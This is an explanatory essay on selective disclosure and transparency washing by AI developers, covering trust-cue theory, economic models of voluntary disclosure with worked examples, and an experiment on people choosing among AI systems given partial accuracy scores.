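# Selective disclosure and transparency washing in AI: how partial openness shapes trust in what a system can do

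## What transparency displays and transparency washing are

A transparency display is something a developer shows to inform others about an AI system. A new model usually comes with a system card, which describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards, and a table of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many chat products also display the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and some attach a label stating how accurate the system is. Critics call it transparency washing when a developer gains a reputation for openness from such displays while withholding information that would change the audience's judgement, even if every statement in the displays is true.

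Suppose a company sells a program that turns doctors' dictation into written notes, and advertises that 94% of the notes have every drug and dose correct. The company tested the program on 1,000 recordings, 900 from quiet consulting rooms and 100 from emergency wards. The program got 882 of the consulting-room recordings right but only 58 of the ward recordings. The 94% figure is accurate, but a hospital that relies on it to buy the program for its emergency ward can expect a wrong drug or dose in about four notes out of ten. The company published the overall figure and withheld the breakdown. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing some of what one knows and withholding the rest.

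### How people read a display

A careful buyer would have asked where the recordings came from, so whether a partial figure misleads depends on the reader as well as the figure. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) separates trustworthiness, which is a property of a system, from trust, which is a person's judgement about that property. People don't observe trustworthiness directly. They infer it from trust cues, which are any pieces of information that lead a person to judge a system or its maker more or less trustworthy. An accuracy figure and the polish of the web page it appears on are both trust cues.

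In this model, cues relate to a system's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is what the system can do and how well, including whether it performs consistently across different groups of people and under changed conditions. Benevolence is about the purpose people built it for, such as whether they meant it to serve its users and protect their privacy. Integrity is the soundness of the process that produces the system's outputs. Test scores relate mainly to ability, a statement of intended use to benevolence, and an explanation of a decision to integrity. The scheme comes from older work on trust between people, which Zieglmeier and Pretschner (2021), in *Trustworthy Transparency by Design*, trace to a model by Mayer and colleagues.

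People then process the cues either by examining the information closely and reasoning from it or by applying a rule of thumb, such as "a well-known company published a high number, so the product is good". Liao and Sundar take this distinction from psychology, where researchers predict that people who lack the motivation or ability to examine the evidence will fall back on the rule of thumb. Most software users lack one or the other most of the time. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people about how they judged websites, in which participants mentioned the site's appearance more often than any other cue.

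Rules of thumb can be useful, since following a competent authority usually works and nobody has time to audit everything. But some have little basis, and AI seems to have produced a few of these, such as the assumptions that a system which explains itself must be capable and that numbers in an explanation are a sign of intelligence. Liao and Sundar built their model from earlier research and illustrated it with an imaginary symptom-checking app, so it is better read as a description of what could go wrong than as a measurement of how often it does. Experiments on explanations test parts of the model directly.

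This model of trust covers trust in the AI model but not in the company, and "integrity" in it means the integrity of a computation. A system card is evidence about both the AI model and the company. Publishing one takes work and exposes the developer to criticism, so a reader may fairly conclude that the company is candid, which is integrity in the older sense that applies to people. But the reader learns about the AI model's ability only from the card's contents. If the dictation company added thirty pages on how it obtained consent for its recordings and which committee reviewed the product, it would deserve some credit, but readers would know no more about the error rate on the emergency ward.

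Readers may not keep the two judgements apart. Research on websites distinguishes trust in a site from trust in a particular message on it, and Liao and Sundar note that users cannot always disentangle such things. Letting the company's candour count in the product's favour isn't foolish either, since a candid company is more likely to have mentioned a serious flaw. The inference holds only if the company would in fact have mentioned it. (Economists have a theory, called unravelling, of when silence gives a seller away.)

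### From ethics washing to transparency washing

"Transparency washing" belongs to a family of terms that began with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerated their environmental credentials to attract environmentally minded customers and investors. "Ethics washing" applied the idea to technology firms. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes it as using a veneer of ethics to ward off regulators or to build trust that the firm may not have earned. By 2021 the accusation was common enough to have provoked a reply, and Elettra Bietti's article in the *Special Issue on Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) discussed it alongside "ethics bashing", the opposite habit of dismissing talk of ethics.

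The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute (2021) introduced the newer term, transparency washing, in *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age*, after looking at transparency initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook. She argues that a focus on transparency distracts the public and regulators from how much power these companies hold and what they do with it, and draws them towards small procedural questions whose answers will change very little. She calls the underlying attitude procedural fetishism. She regards her critique as wider than that of ethics washing because it covers a whole style of regulation that has companies follow steps and publish reports without addressing their conduct.

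A later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), offers a mechanism based on psychological research from the 1980s, which found that people's sense of whether they have received justice depends more on the procedure than on the outcome. A company can therefore make a policy look legitimate by adding visible procedures without changing the policy itself. The chapter's main example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews individual decisions but not the company's overarching policies. Another example is closer to selective disclosure, because Google publicized the existence of oversight but withheld information that people needed to judge it. In 2019, Google announced an outside advisory council to help apply its AI principles, then refused to reveal how it had chosen a controversial member, and dropped the council after employees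 protested.

In Zalnieriute's sense, transparency washing is possible even with complete disclosure. A company that faced no limit on what it could build or sell could publish every test result it had and still be washing, because the results would draw public attention away from the lack of limits. People who study AI documentation tend to use the term more narrowly, for disclosure that omits facts that would change a reader's judgement. The term reached them partly through *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores how much the developers of large AI models disclose. It quotes Zalnieriute's definition and describes transparency washing as "the illusion of progress". Its successor, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), lists transparency washing among its own limitations, along with the risk that companies will game the index. A developer can indeed raise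 its score by publishing more without behaving any better.

### False claims and justified silence

AI washing is different from transparency washing, despite the similar name. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) defines it as exaggerating, misleading or falsely advertising the use of AI in a company's products or strategy. A firm that sells "AI-powered" bookkeeping while clerks do the sums by hand is AI washing, and an investigator can establish this by comparing the claim with the facts. The dictation company's 94% would pass that comparison. Both practices depend on the fact that outsiders cannot easily check what a developer knows. The word "misleading" in the definition blurs the distinction, because a true statement can mislead, but false or exaggerated claims still deserve their own category, if only because prosecutors already know how to handle them.

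Whether selective disclosure is wrong depends on what the developer left out and why. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state's government, lists the usual reasons for withholding information. Publication may expose personal information, show attackers where a system is weak, or reveal trade secrets to competitors. Reporting requirements may also slow development or, under American law, raise the objection that the state is compelling speech.

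The report accepts that these reasons have weight but argues that they justify less secrecy than companies suggest. Most of what outsiders want to know about a model contains no personal data. Developers can describe risks in general terms without helping attackers, and can report the details of a specific vulnerability to the people able to fix it before anyone publishes them. Releasing facts that competitors already know does developers little harm. The report also makes the broader claim that the industry is so immature that it could be more open with almost no loss of security or profit. It offers little support for this claim, which is more convincing for some kinds of information than for others. Reporting accuracy separately for each type of recording reveals no patient's identity or trade secret. But a developer probably serves the public by withholding a working method for getting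 past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons.

A developer can also disclose information to some parties without making it public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* mentions disclosure to a government or to the business customers who build on a model. The index gives no credit for either, because it counts only what is public.

Another respectable reason to publish less is that too much information can cloud a reader's understanding of a system. Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) discuss this "confusion effect" in *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, though they add that the studies behind it are small and subjective. Some of that work suggests that extra detail also lowers trust. If so, honest developers have a reason to say less, which dishonest developers can use as an excuse.

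The tobacco industry's warning label is an example of unjustified selection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that in 1966 American cigarette packets began to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The warning was true, but the companies had lobbied for it in place of a stronger one, and their own research had already confirmed the harm.

### Intent or effect

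In the tobacco case, internal documents later established the motive. Outsiders seldom have such documents for an AI company, and writers on transparency washing disagree about whether that evidence is necessary.

Bednarz and Zalnieriute argue that procedural fetishism is "an intentional strategy" to obscure concentrated corporate power. The original 2021 definition is more guarded because it describes what a focus on transparency "acts as", though it also traces that focus to a corporate agenda. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* leaves out motive and defines transparency washing as the futile pursuit of transparency without any more substantive change. Under that definition, the cause may be a badly drafted rule. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. A law meant to protect personal information may require developers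 to state whether their training data include any. A developer can comply fully and in good faith without telling a person whether the data include her own records.

Mei and colleagues are inconsistent about whether intent matters. They define honest transparency as true, as comprehensive as necessary and free of any intent to deceive, yet their definition of deception includes disclosures that mislead "intentionally or unintentionally". Separate terms for the two cases would have been clearer, and Ehsan and Riedl (2021) had already proposed a pair in *Explainability Pitfalls*. A dark pattern is a design intended to trick users, while an explainability pitfall is an explanation that misleads them without anyone intending it to. In their own study, for example, unlabelled numbers unintentionally made a robot seem more intelligent.

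A company's motive is hard to determine even when the company states it. Mei and colleagues recall that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, citing the danger of malicious use, and never released GPT-3 for download, selling access to it instead. Caution and commercial interest both favored restricting access, so an observer who sees only the restrictions cannot tell how much each contributed. That is a good reason to judge displays by their effects. Judging developers by effects alone would be too harsh, however, because it would condemn someone who published everything in good faith and was misunderstood. A workable middle ground is to judge developers by what they know. Ehsan and Riedl observe that anyone who sets a pitfall on purpose turns it into a dark pattern, and it seems reasonable to extend this to a developer who learns that readers are misreading a display and leaves it unchanged.

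### Calibrated trust

The usual standard for judging a display by its effect is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. A display can therefore succeed by lowering people's trust in a weak system. Displays can make a system seem more or less reliable than it is, and the dictation company's single figure of 94% does both. It greatly overstates the program's accuracy on the emergency ward and slightly understates it in the consulting room, where the program gets 98% of notes right. A doctor there who rechecks every note is spending time on errors that are rarer than she thinks. Developers can cause larger underestimates by keeping a model's strongest results private for security reasons, or by attaching the same general warning to everything it produces. Presentation can have the same effect, as Zieglmeier and Pretschner cite findings that badly framed or overly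 technical information reduces trust.

Liao and Sundar turn the standard into conditions for a good cue. The developer must use it truthfully, without intent to deceive. It must reflect something real about the model's trustworthiness, and it must lead its intended readers to well-calibrated judgements. How well it meets this last condition is a matter of degree and depends on the readers, since a statistician and a hurried nurse may form different beliefs from the same table. The 94% reflects something real, and the company may have published it without meaning to deceive anyone, but it does not lead readers to well-calibrated judgements.

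Researchers can check whether trust is calibrated by changing a system's quality and observing whether trust changes with it. Automation researchers, whose earlier work Liao and Sundar summarise, have argued that trust should also distinguish the parts of a system that work well from the parts that don't. The dictation label supports neither calibration nor this distinction well. If the program's accuracy on ward recordings fell from 58% to 40%, the advertised figure would fall only from 94% to about 92%, and few buyers would notice. A program that failed on every ward recording could still truthfully be labelled 88% accurate.

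## What economic theory predicts about selective disclosure

Unravelling is a process in which every seller except the worst reveals the quality of its product, because buyers treat silence as bad news. If it worked fully for AI, partial disclosure would mislead nobody. A hospital shopping for dictation software would notice that an advertisement gave no accuracy figure for emergency wards and assume it was terrible, so any company with a tolerable figure would publish it. But the argument holds only under strict conditions, and when one of these conditions fails, developers can profit from withholding results.

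### The unravelling argument

Suppose many developers each hold a test score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay more for a product they expect to be better. If nobody publishes, buyers expect 0.5 from everyone, so any developer with a score above 0.5 gains by publishing it. The developers who stay silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by publishing too, and the average among those still silent drops to 0.125. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

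The argument holds even for a monopolist. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered this case because new products often have only one seller and buyers know little about them. His example is a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may label a box vaguely but may not lie. If a box is labeled "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty. By the same logic, a buyer should read an advertised accuracy of "over 90%" as 90%.

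Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result with an argument about averages. A seller can always get what its product is worth by disclosing everything, so no seller will choose a report that leads buyers to undervalue the product. Rational buyers' estimates of value must be right on average across all sellers. If no estimate is too low and the average is right, none can be too high, so the sellers have hidden nothing that matters to the buyer.

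Both proofs assume that sellers know their own quality, that they cannot lie, and that buyers reason correctly about sellers' motives. Grossman also limits his proof to statements that cost almost nothing to make or check, such as the weight of a diamond, and excludes promises that a product will "make the buyer happy." Milgrom points out a more demanding assumption, that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts in the report.

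In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose anyway. The case for requiring disclosure therefore depends partly on how real markets differ from the model.

### When disclosure is costly

In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, a firm that discloses its information pays a fixed cost, for example because competitors learn from it. Smith works through a simplified version in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides. Firms disclose only if their quality is above some threshold T. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well whether or not it discloses, so T minus the cost c must equal the average quality of the firms below T. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, which gives T = 2c.

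If publishing costs 0.1, developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent. If it costs 0.25, half of them stay silent, and at 0.5 or more nobody publishes. Rational buyers still judge the silent group correctly on average, but the group includes some decent products along with the terrible ones. Buyers who overestimate the cost will be too forgiving of silence, so developers have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of publication to security or trade secrets.

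A fixed cost is a simplification, because the harm from publishing can depend on the result. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that encourages them. A firm will want to publish evidence that it has pulled ahead with a method nobody else can use, but evidence of strong demand for a type of product encourages others to make it. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news may provoke an outside party to do something that hurts the firm. In some equilibria of that model, firms disclose only middling results and hide the worst and the best. An AI developer could similarly stay silent about a model strong enough to alarm regulators, and readers who took the silence as a sign of weak abilities would underestimate the model.

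### When readers don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when competitors could not use it. One reason, in the model Smith presents, is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates this with a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but says nothing after a bad one, and buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one.

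Take the 0-to-1 scale again, and let q be the probability that a developer has a test result. The developer publishes any result above a threshold t, which must equal the average quality behind silence:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + q t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q t]

The terms with 1 − q represent developers with no result, whose quality averages 0.5. The other terms represent developers that hide a result below t, whose quality averages t/2. The solution is t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

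With q = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 have no result, 207 hide one and 293 publish. A rational reader values each of the 707 silent products at 0.41, which is correct on average but wrong for most of them. The reader overrates the products with hidden results, which average only 0.21. Because some developers conceal their results, the reader also underrates the untested products of honest developers, which average 0.5.

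A naive reader assumes that a silent developer is an average one and values its product at 0.5. The size of this mistake depends on how many developers have results:

| Probability that a developer has a result (q) | Average quality behind silence (t) | Average of the hidden results | Naive reader's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
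| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

As testing becomes more common, developers hide a smaller share of their results, but the naive reader's error about a silent developer grows. These figures assume that most readers are rational. If all readers were naive, developers would hide every result below 0.5.

Readers can also misjudge silence by underestimating how much a developer knows. Suppose that 80% of developers have a result but readers believe that only half do. Reasoning correctly from that belief, readers value silence at 0.41, but the true average among silent developers is about 0.32. A reputation for openness could cause this error, because readers who think a developer publishes whatever it finds will assume that a missing result means nobody ran the test. Transparency washing would then weaken the suspicion of silence that drives unravelling.

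Smith shows that developers of strong models won't necessarily publish more than others. When quality follows a bell curve, the share of firms that disclose in this economic model doesn't depend on their average quality. If readers know that a developer's models are usually excellent, they expect excellent results, so the developer has a reason to hide results that are merely good.

Outside evidence can prompt a firm to disclose results it had withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider a case where investors learn bad news on their own. The manager may then release information showing that things are less bad than investors fear, which suggests that the manager had been withholding it. In the example with q = 0.5, a developer with a score of 0.3 would stay silent. If outsiders then proved that its product scored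 below 0.4, the threshold would fall to about 0.17 and the developer would publish. An observer would still need the date of the test to know whether the developer had withheld the score or had only run the test in response. More generally, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that public information can increase voluntary disclosure, contrary to the common expectation.

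It would also help if readers knew which tests a developer had run. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studies investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news must be for the firm to withhold it. A developer that published a list of its tests, without scores, would find it harder to explain withholding any of the results.

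### When readers see only the best results

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer has at most one result. In practice a developer may have hundreds, and nobody will read them all. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only k of N facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the k most favourable.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests whose scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then publishes only the best three. The expected average of all ten is 0.5, but the expected average of the best three is about 0.82, because the expected values of the highest, second-highest and third-highest scores are 10/11, 9/11 and 8/11. Each published score is accurate, but a reader who takes the three as typical will overestimate the model's average score by about 0.32 in expectation.

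A reader who knows that the three published scores are the best of ten can correct for the selection. The other seven scores must lie below the worst published one, which is typically around 0.73, so they average about 0.36. This brings the average of all ten back to 0.5. The correction fails if the reader has the wrong number of tests. Someone who thinks there were five will estimate an average of about 0.64. A developer can also publish better scores without improving its model by running more tests, since the best three of thirty such scores average about 0.94. The same arithmetic applies to a public leaderboard if a developer privately tests many versions of a model and enters the best. Milgrom suggested modelling a seller who has a number of facts that buyers can't verify, but left the problem to others.

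Long documents can have much the same effect as omission. Grossman excludes this case by considering only facts that are easy to communicate. He contrasts them with a doctor's contribution to research on ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to understand. A developer could publish ten scores, put the best three in the summary and leave the rest in an appendix that few people open. A rational reader would treat the unread appendix much like silence, but actual readers may trust the developer more because the document is long, even if they haven't read all of it.

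### Whether people distrust silence

The theory depends on readers being suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs, which helps distinguish receivers who misjudge silence from those who understand it but act carelessly.

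Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so complete unravelling did not occur. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average. Receivers acted largely in line with their stated beliefs, but many underestimated how unfavourable the withheld information was, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. This made withholding it a reasonable choice for senders.

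A small change to the first example shows how much a few trusting readers matter. Suppose that every developer has a result and everybody knows it, but a fraction n of readers are naive and still value a silent product at 0.5. If developers care about the average opinion of their product, they hide scores below n/(1 + n). With no naive readers, this threshold is 0 and every developer discloses. It rises to about 0.17 when a fifth of readers are naive, and to about 0.33 when half are. When half are naive, silent products average about 0.17, a third of the 0.5 that naive readers assume.

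The finding about feedback is probably the most important one for AI. Participants in an experiment can play the same game many times and learn what silence usually conceals. A person who buys an AI product may discover that it makes mistakes, but seldom learns whether the developer had measured them beforehand. The experiment used an abstract game, so it can't show how suspicious people are of an incomplete system card. But receivers were too trusting even in this very simple setting, which shows that a sender can benefit from silence without a complicated document.

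### Evidence from environmental reports

Companies' environmental reports offer a comparison from outside the laboratory. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) covers 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, when many large corporations were beginning to report their environmental impact. It treats greenwashing as a type of selective disclosure, in which a company reports its relatively harmless impacts and conceals worse ones. The study is unusually relevant to AI because it examines how well the published information represents the whole, not just whether a company published anything.

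Theory gives conflicting predictions about which companies will disclose most selectively. As Marquis and Toffel explain in an earlier draft of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, the worst polluters have the most to hide, and accounting research suggests they will publish only their flattering figures. But they also attract the most attention from activists and journalists, and getting caught can badly damage a company's reputation, which should discourage them from disclosing selectively. In the paper's data, more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international norms of transparency.

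This evidence is observational, so something other than scrutiny may explain part of the pattern. The pattern does fit the theory's emphasis on what outsiders already know. Anyone can guess that a mining company pollutes, so a report that omits pollution will look suspicious, but a weakness in an AI system may be invisible until somebody tests for it. If the comparison holds, scrutiny should make the most closely watched AI developers more careful about omitting flaws that outsiders already suspect, but it should have much less effect on whether they disclose flaws that nobody has thought to look for.

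### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a model that is available to them, so a developer that publishes a false score runs some risk of exposure. They usually cannot repeat a test that used private questions or an unreleased version of the model. Milgrom's proof requires that outsiders can verify what is disclosed and also know when something is withheld, but checking a published score does not show whether the developer has unpublished ones.

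Whether readers know that a result exists varies by test. Smith makes a similar distinction between companies. Outsiders know that a firm has the profit figures for each of its divisions, so if it withholds them, the likely reason is the cost of disclosure. They may not know whether a drug company has received the results of a clinical trial, so Dye's model suits that case better. In AI, a well-known benchmark that is cheap to run is like the divisional profits. Readers can assume that a large developer has the score, and should be suspicious if it is missing from a table. A test of how often a model misreads prescriptions in a noisy ward is more like the clinical trial, because the developer may never have run it. Unravelling should therefore work best for the standard scores that readers already expect to see, and worst for the specialised results that a particular buyer may need most.

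The basic models also assume that everyone agrees which results are good, which is reasonable for error rates but not for every ability. An AI system's skill at finding software flaws may attract customers but worry a regulator, and the developer has to address both in the same public document. When readers disagree about which result would be worst, they cannot just assume the worst about a missing one.

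Sceptics may protect other people less in AI than in financial markets. When professional investors distrust a company's silence, they can push its share price down, so inexperienced investors pay less too. There is no equivalent price to adjust an ordinary user's trust in a chatbot. An expert may notice that a system card omits an important test while millions of other people keep relying on the product for the task that the test covers.

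Developers are more open than the theory predicts in one respect, since their system cards do describe failures. Ordinary companies also disclose bad news, and Smith cites research from 2020 which found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often they do so. He attributes the gap partly to the models' assumption that managers care only about the short-term share price. Real managers may worry about lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. Wanting that reputation can make a developer honest if outsiders are likely to discover what it hides. Otherwise, the developer can earn the same reputation by admitting minor flaws and keeping quiet about a serious one.

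## An experiment on choosing AI systems with partial information

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each, either alone or by delegating to one of ten AI systems. The researchers fixed what was disclosed about the systems, whereas players in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game chose what to reveal about abstract secrets. Some people saw a correct accuracy score for each system, but not another fact they needed. The scores helped when a minority of the systems were bad and when six of the ten were. When nine were bad, even a system with a high score was usually a worse choice than deciding alone, but people kept using the systems.

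### A market for lemons

The experiment adapts an idea that the economist George Akerlof published in 1970. In American slang, a lemon is a car with hidden defects. If buyers of used cars can't tell lemons from good cars, they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the share of lemons rises, buyers offer less, and still more owners of good cars refuse to sell. Unravelling would prevent this only if there were a test that good cars could pass and lemons couldn't.

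In the AI version, a good system gets 90% of decisions right and a lemon gets 15%. Lemons have poor training data, so they fail on new cases, but a third of them do well on a standard test, as all the good systems do. The accuracy score is the test result, about 90% for a system that did well and about 65% for one that did badly. Every system with a low score is therefore a lemon, but some with high scores are lemons too. Like the dictation company's 94%, the score is accurate for the test but may be far from the system's accuracy on the user's own cases.

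Each participant made ten decisions on each of three tasks: judging whether a picture of a skin lesion showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Delegating to an AI system was free, and the system's answer then counted as the participant's own. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer had been right. The pool of systems changed each time, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it. Based on earlier studies of the same tasks, the researchers assumed that people alone would be right about 55% of the time.

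The pool held three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group. For each number of lemons, 50 people saw only the systems' names and another 50 saw the accuracy scores. Another 30 people, all with nine lemons, saw both the accuracy scores and the quality of the training data, which was enough to identify the one good system with certainty. People had to move the cursor over a system to see any of this information.

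### Why a true score can point to a losing choice

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a high-scoring system is good. If λ is the share of lemons in the pool, the high scorers consist of all the good systems and a third of the lemons, so:

P(good | high score) = (1 − λ) / [(1 − λ) + λ/3]

With six lemons, four good systems and two lemons score high, so a high-scoring system has a 2/3 chance of being good. Its expected accuracy is 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15% = 65%. With nine lemons, one good system and three lemons score high, so the chance falls to 1/4 and the expected accuracy to about 34%.

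| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a system picked blindly | Chance that a high scorer is good | Accuracy of a high scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 7/8 | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 2/3 | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 1/4 | 34% |

The displayed score is about 90% in every row. With six lemons, a person who trusts it does ten points better than the 55% they could expect working alone, but with nine they do 21 points worse. The scores still make the market safer because they raise the share of lemons the pool can contain before choosing a system stops beating working alone. That limit is about 47% for a person who picks blindly and about 72% for one who picks a high scorer.

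These figures follow from the accuracies that Erlei and colleagues state. Their table of expected payoffs gives the same figures for six lemons but not for three or nine. The nine-lemon column matches what the payoffs would be if people were right 50% of the time instead of 55%. The differences are small and don't change which choices pay.

In the nine-lemon pool, delegating to a high scorer is worse than deciding alone only if the lemons are right less than about 43% of the time. All three tasks have two possible answers, so lemons that merely guessed would be right half the time. A high scorer would then be right 60% of the time, and delegating to it would still beat deciding alone. Accuracy below 43% is easy to imagine for a task with many possible answers, such as transcribing a drug's name and dose, but it would be odd for a yes-or-no question.

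Applying Bayes' rule also requires some idea of how common lemons are, and the paper is inconsistent about whether participants had one. Its model assumes that people who see scores can observe the share of lemons, but its description of the procedure says the researchers didn't tell them. Participants could have calculated the share if they knew that a third of lemons score high, which the paper treats as public knowledge. Few people would think of doing so while looking at a picture of a mole, though the arithmetic is simple. For every two lemons that score low, one scores high, so six low scores in a pool of ten mean that three of the other four systems are lemons as well.

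### What people did with the scores

Accuracy scores raised earnings by 36.4 coins per task with three lemons and by 23.8 coins with six. Each task had ten decisions, so these gains equal about 1.2 and 0.8 more correct answers per task. With nine lemons, the estimated gain was 8 coins, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The gains came from choosing better systems. The table shows the share of delegated decisions that went to a lemon, alongside the share that would result from ignoring the low scorers and picking at random from the rest.

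| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy scores | Random pick among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

People who saw only names did about as well as if they had chosen blindly. With three lemons, the scores cut the share of delegations that went to lemons by about 27 percentage points. Replacing a lemon with a good system raises the chance of a right answer by 75 percentage points, and people delegated about six decisions in ten, so the expected gain is about 36 coins per task. The same calculation gives 24 coins for six lemons and 6 for nine, close to the measured gains. One sentence in the paper has lemons giving *wrong* answers 15% of the time, but the earnings make sense only if lemons are right 15% of the time.

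Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less well as lemons became more common. They report that the share of delegations going to lemons was 15 percentage points too high with six lemons and 55 points too high with nine. But they appear to have compared it with the share of high-scoring lemons among all ten systems, which is 20% with six lemons and 30% with nine. A person who avoids low scorers chooses from only six systems in the first case and four in the second, so the benchmarks should be 33% and 75%. By that standard, people did almost as well as the scores allowed with six lemons and about ten points worse than the scores allowed with nine.

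Those ten points still need explaining. If people chose at random among the high scorers, nearly four in ten of their delegations must have gone to systems with low scores to produce a figure of 84.5%. Laziness does not obviously explain this, because this group moved the cursor over more systems than any other group that had information to look at. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the more capable participants had learned to stop delegating, which left others to make most of these choices, or that the scores took more effort to interpret when so many systems were bad. The 5.5% in the three-lemon pool is also puzzling, because it is lower than the scores alone should make possible. The display may have contained some other clue.

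The scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated. Across the groups with and without scores, people delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. The estimate of the scores' effect with three lemons is too imprecise to rule out a fair-sized increase, and in that pool the scores did raise the share of people who delegated every decision in a task by 16 percentage points. In the other two pools, there is no sign that showing high scores made people delegate more.

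### Better than silence, worse than full information

Compared with no disclosure, partial disclosure clearly raised earnings in two of the three markets and did no detectable harm in the third. If high but incomplete scores created false confidence, they should have done the most harm in the nine-lemon market, but people there delegated no more with scores than without them. This is evidence against the idea that any partial display will make people rely too much on AI.

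With nine lemons, test scores alone helped people much less than full information did. People who saw the scores earned 8 coins more per task than people who saw only names, while people who also saw the quality of the training data earned 91.4 more. The information about training data was therefore worth about 83 coins per task, or nearly three right answers in ten. Publishing a test score helps users if the developer would otherwise have published nothing, but a developer that knows its training data are poor and publishes only the score is withholding most of what users need.

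Erlei and colleagues lean towards the favourable reading. They point out that people with scores and three lemons earned about as much as people with full information and nine lemons, and take this as a reason to design disclosures that people can act on instead of complete ones. But the two groups faced very different markets, so the comparison can't show that a score is as useful as full information. Erlei and colleagues also write that the scores were strong enough to offset a doubling of the lemons, but their regression with controls for personal characteristics shows only a partial offset. Going from three lemons to six cost people without scores about 39 coins per task. People with scores and six lemons still earned 14 coins less than people with no scores and three lemons, so the scores recovered a little under two thirds of the loss.

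The nine-lemon market also supports the less favourable reading, because nobody there should have delegated without full information. People with scores chose lemons so often that their delegated answers would have been right only about 27% of the time. If they were right 55% of the time alone, delegating a third of their decisions cost them about 28 coins per task, more than three times what they gained from the scores. They failed to discount the high scores for the number of bad systems in the market. But people who saw no scores delegated about as often, so the scores didn't cause the excess delegation, though they did too little to correct it.

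Erlei and colleagues asked people several times how many of the ten systems they thought were lemons. Without scores, people guessed too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and their guesses barely improved even though they got feedback after every decision. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this kind of learning more closely. Its 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, and the AI's accuracy differed between the tasks. People revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, so that someone who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three to four points higher at the start of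 the next. Their decisions to delegate followed these beliefs. Because the study concerns learning from successes and failures rather than from scores, it best explains why people without scores adjusted so little. It also suggests that a misleading first impression would wear off slowly.

People also relied too little on good systems, so complete and accurate disclosure was not enough to produce calibrated trust. With full information they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 decisions, or nearly five right answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but they didn't test these. Effort may be another reason, since people had to search a pool of ten for the good system each time, and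 delegating to it instead of deciding alone was worth only about three and a half pence on average.

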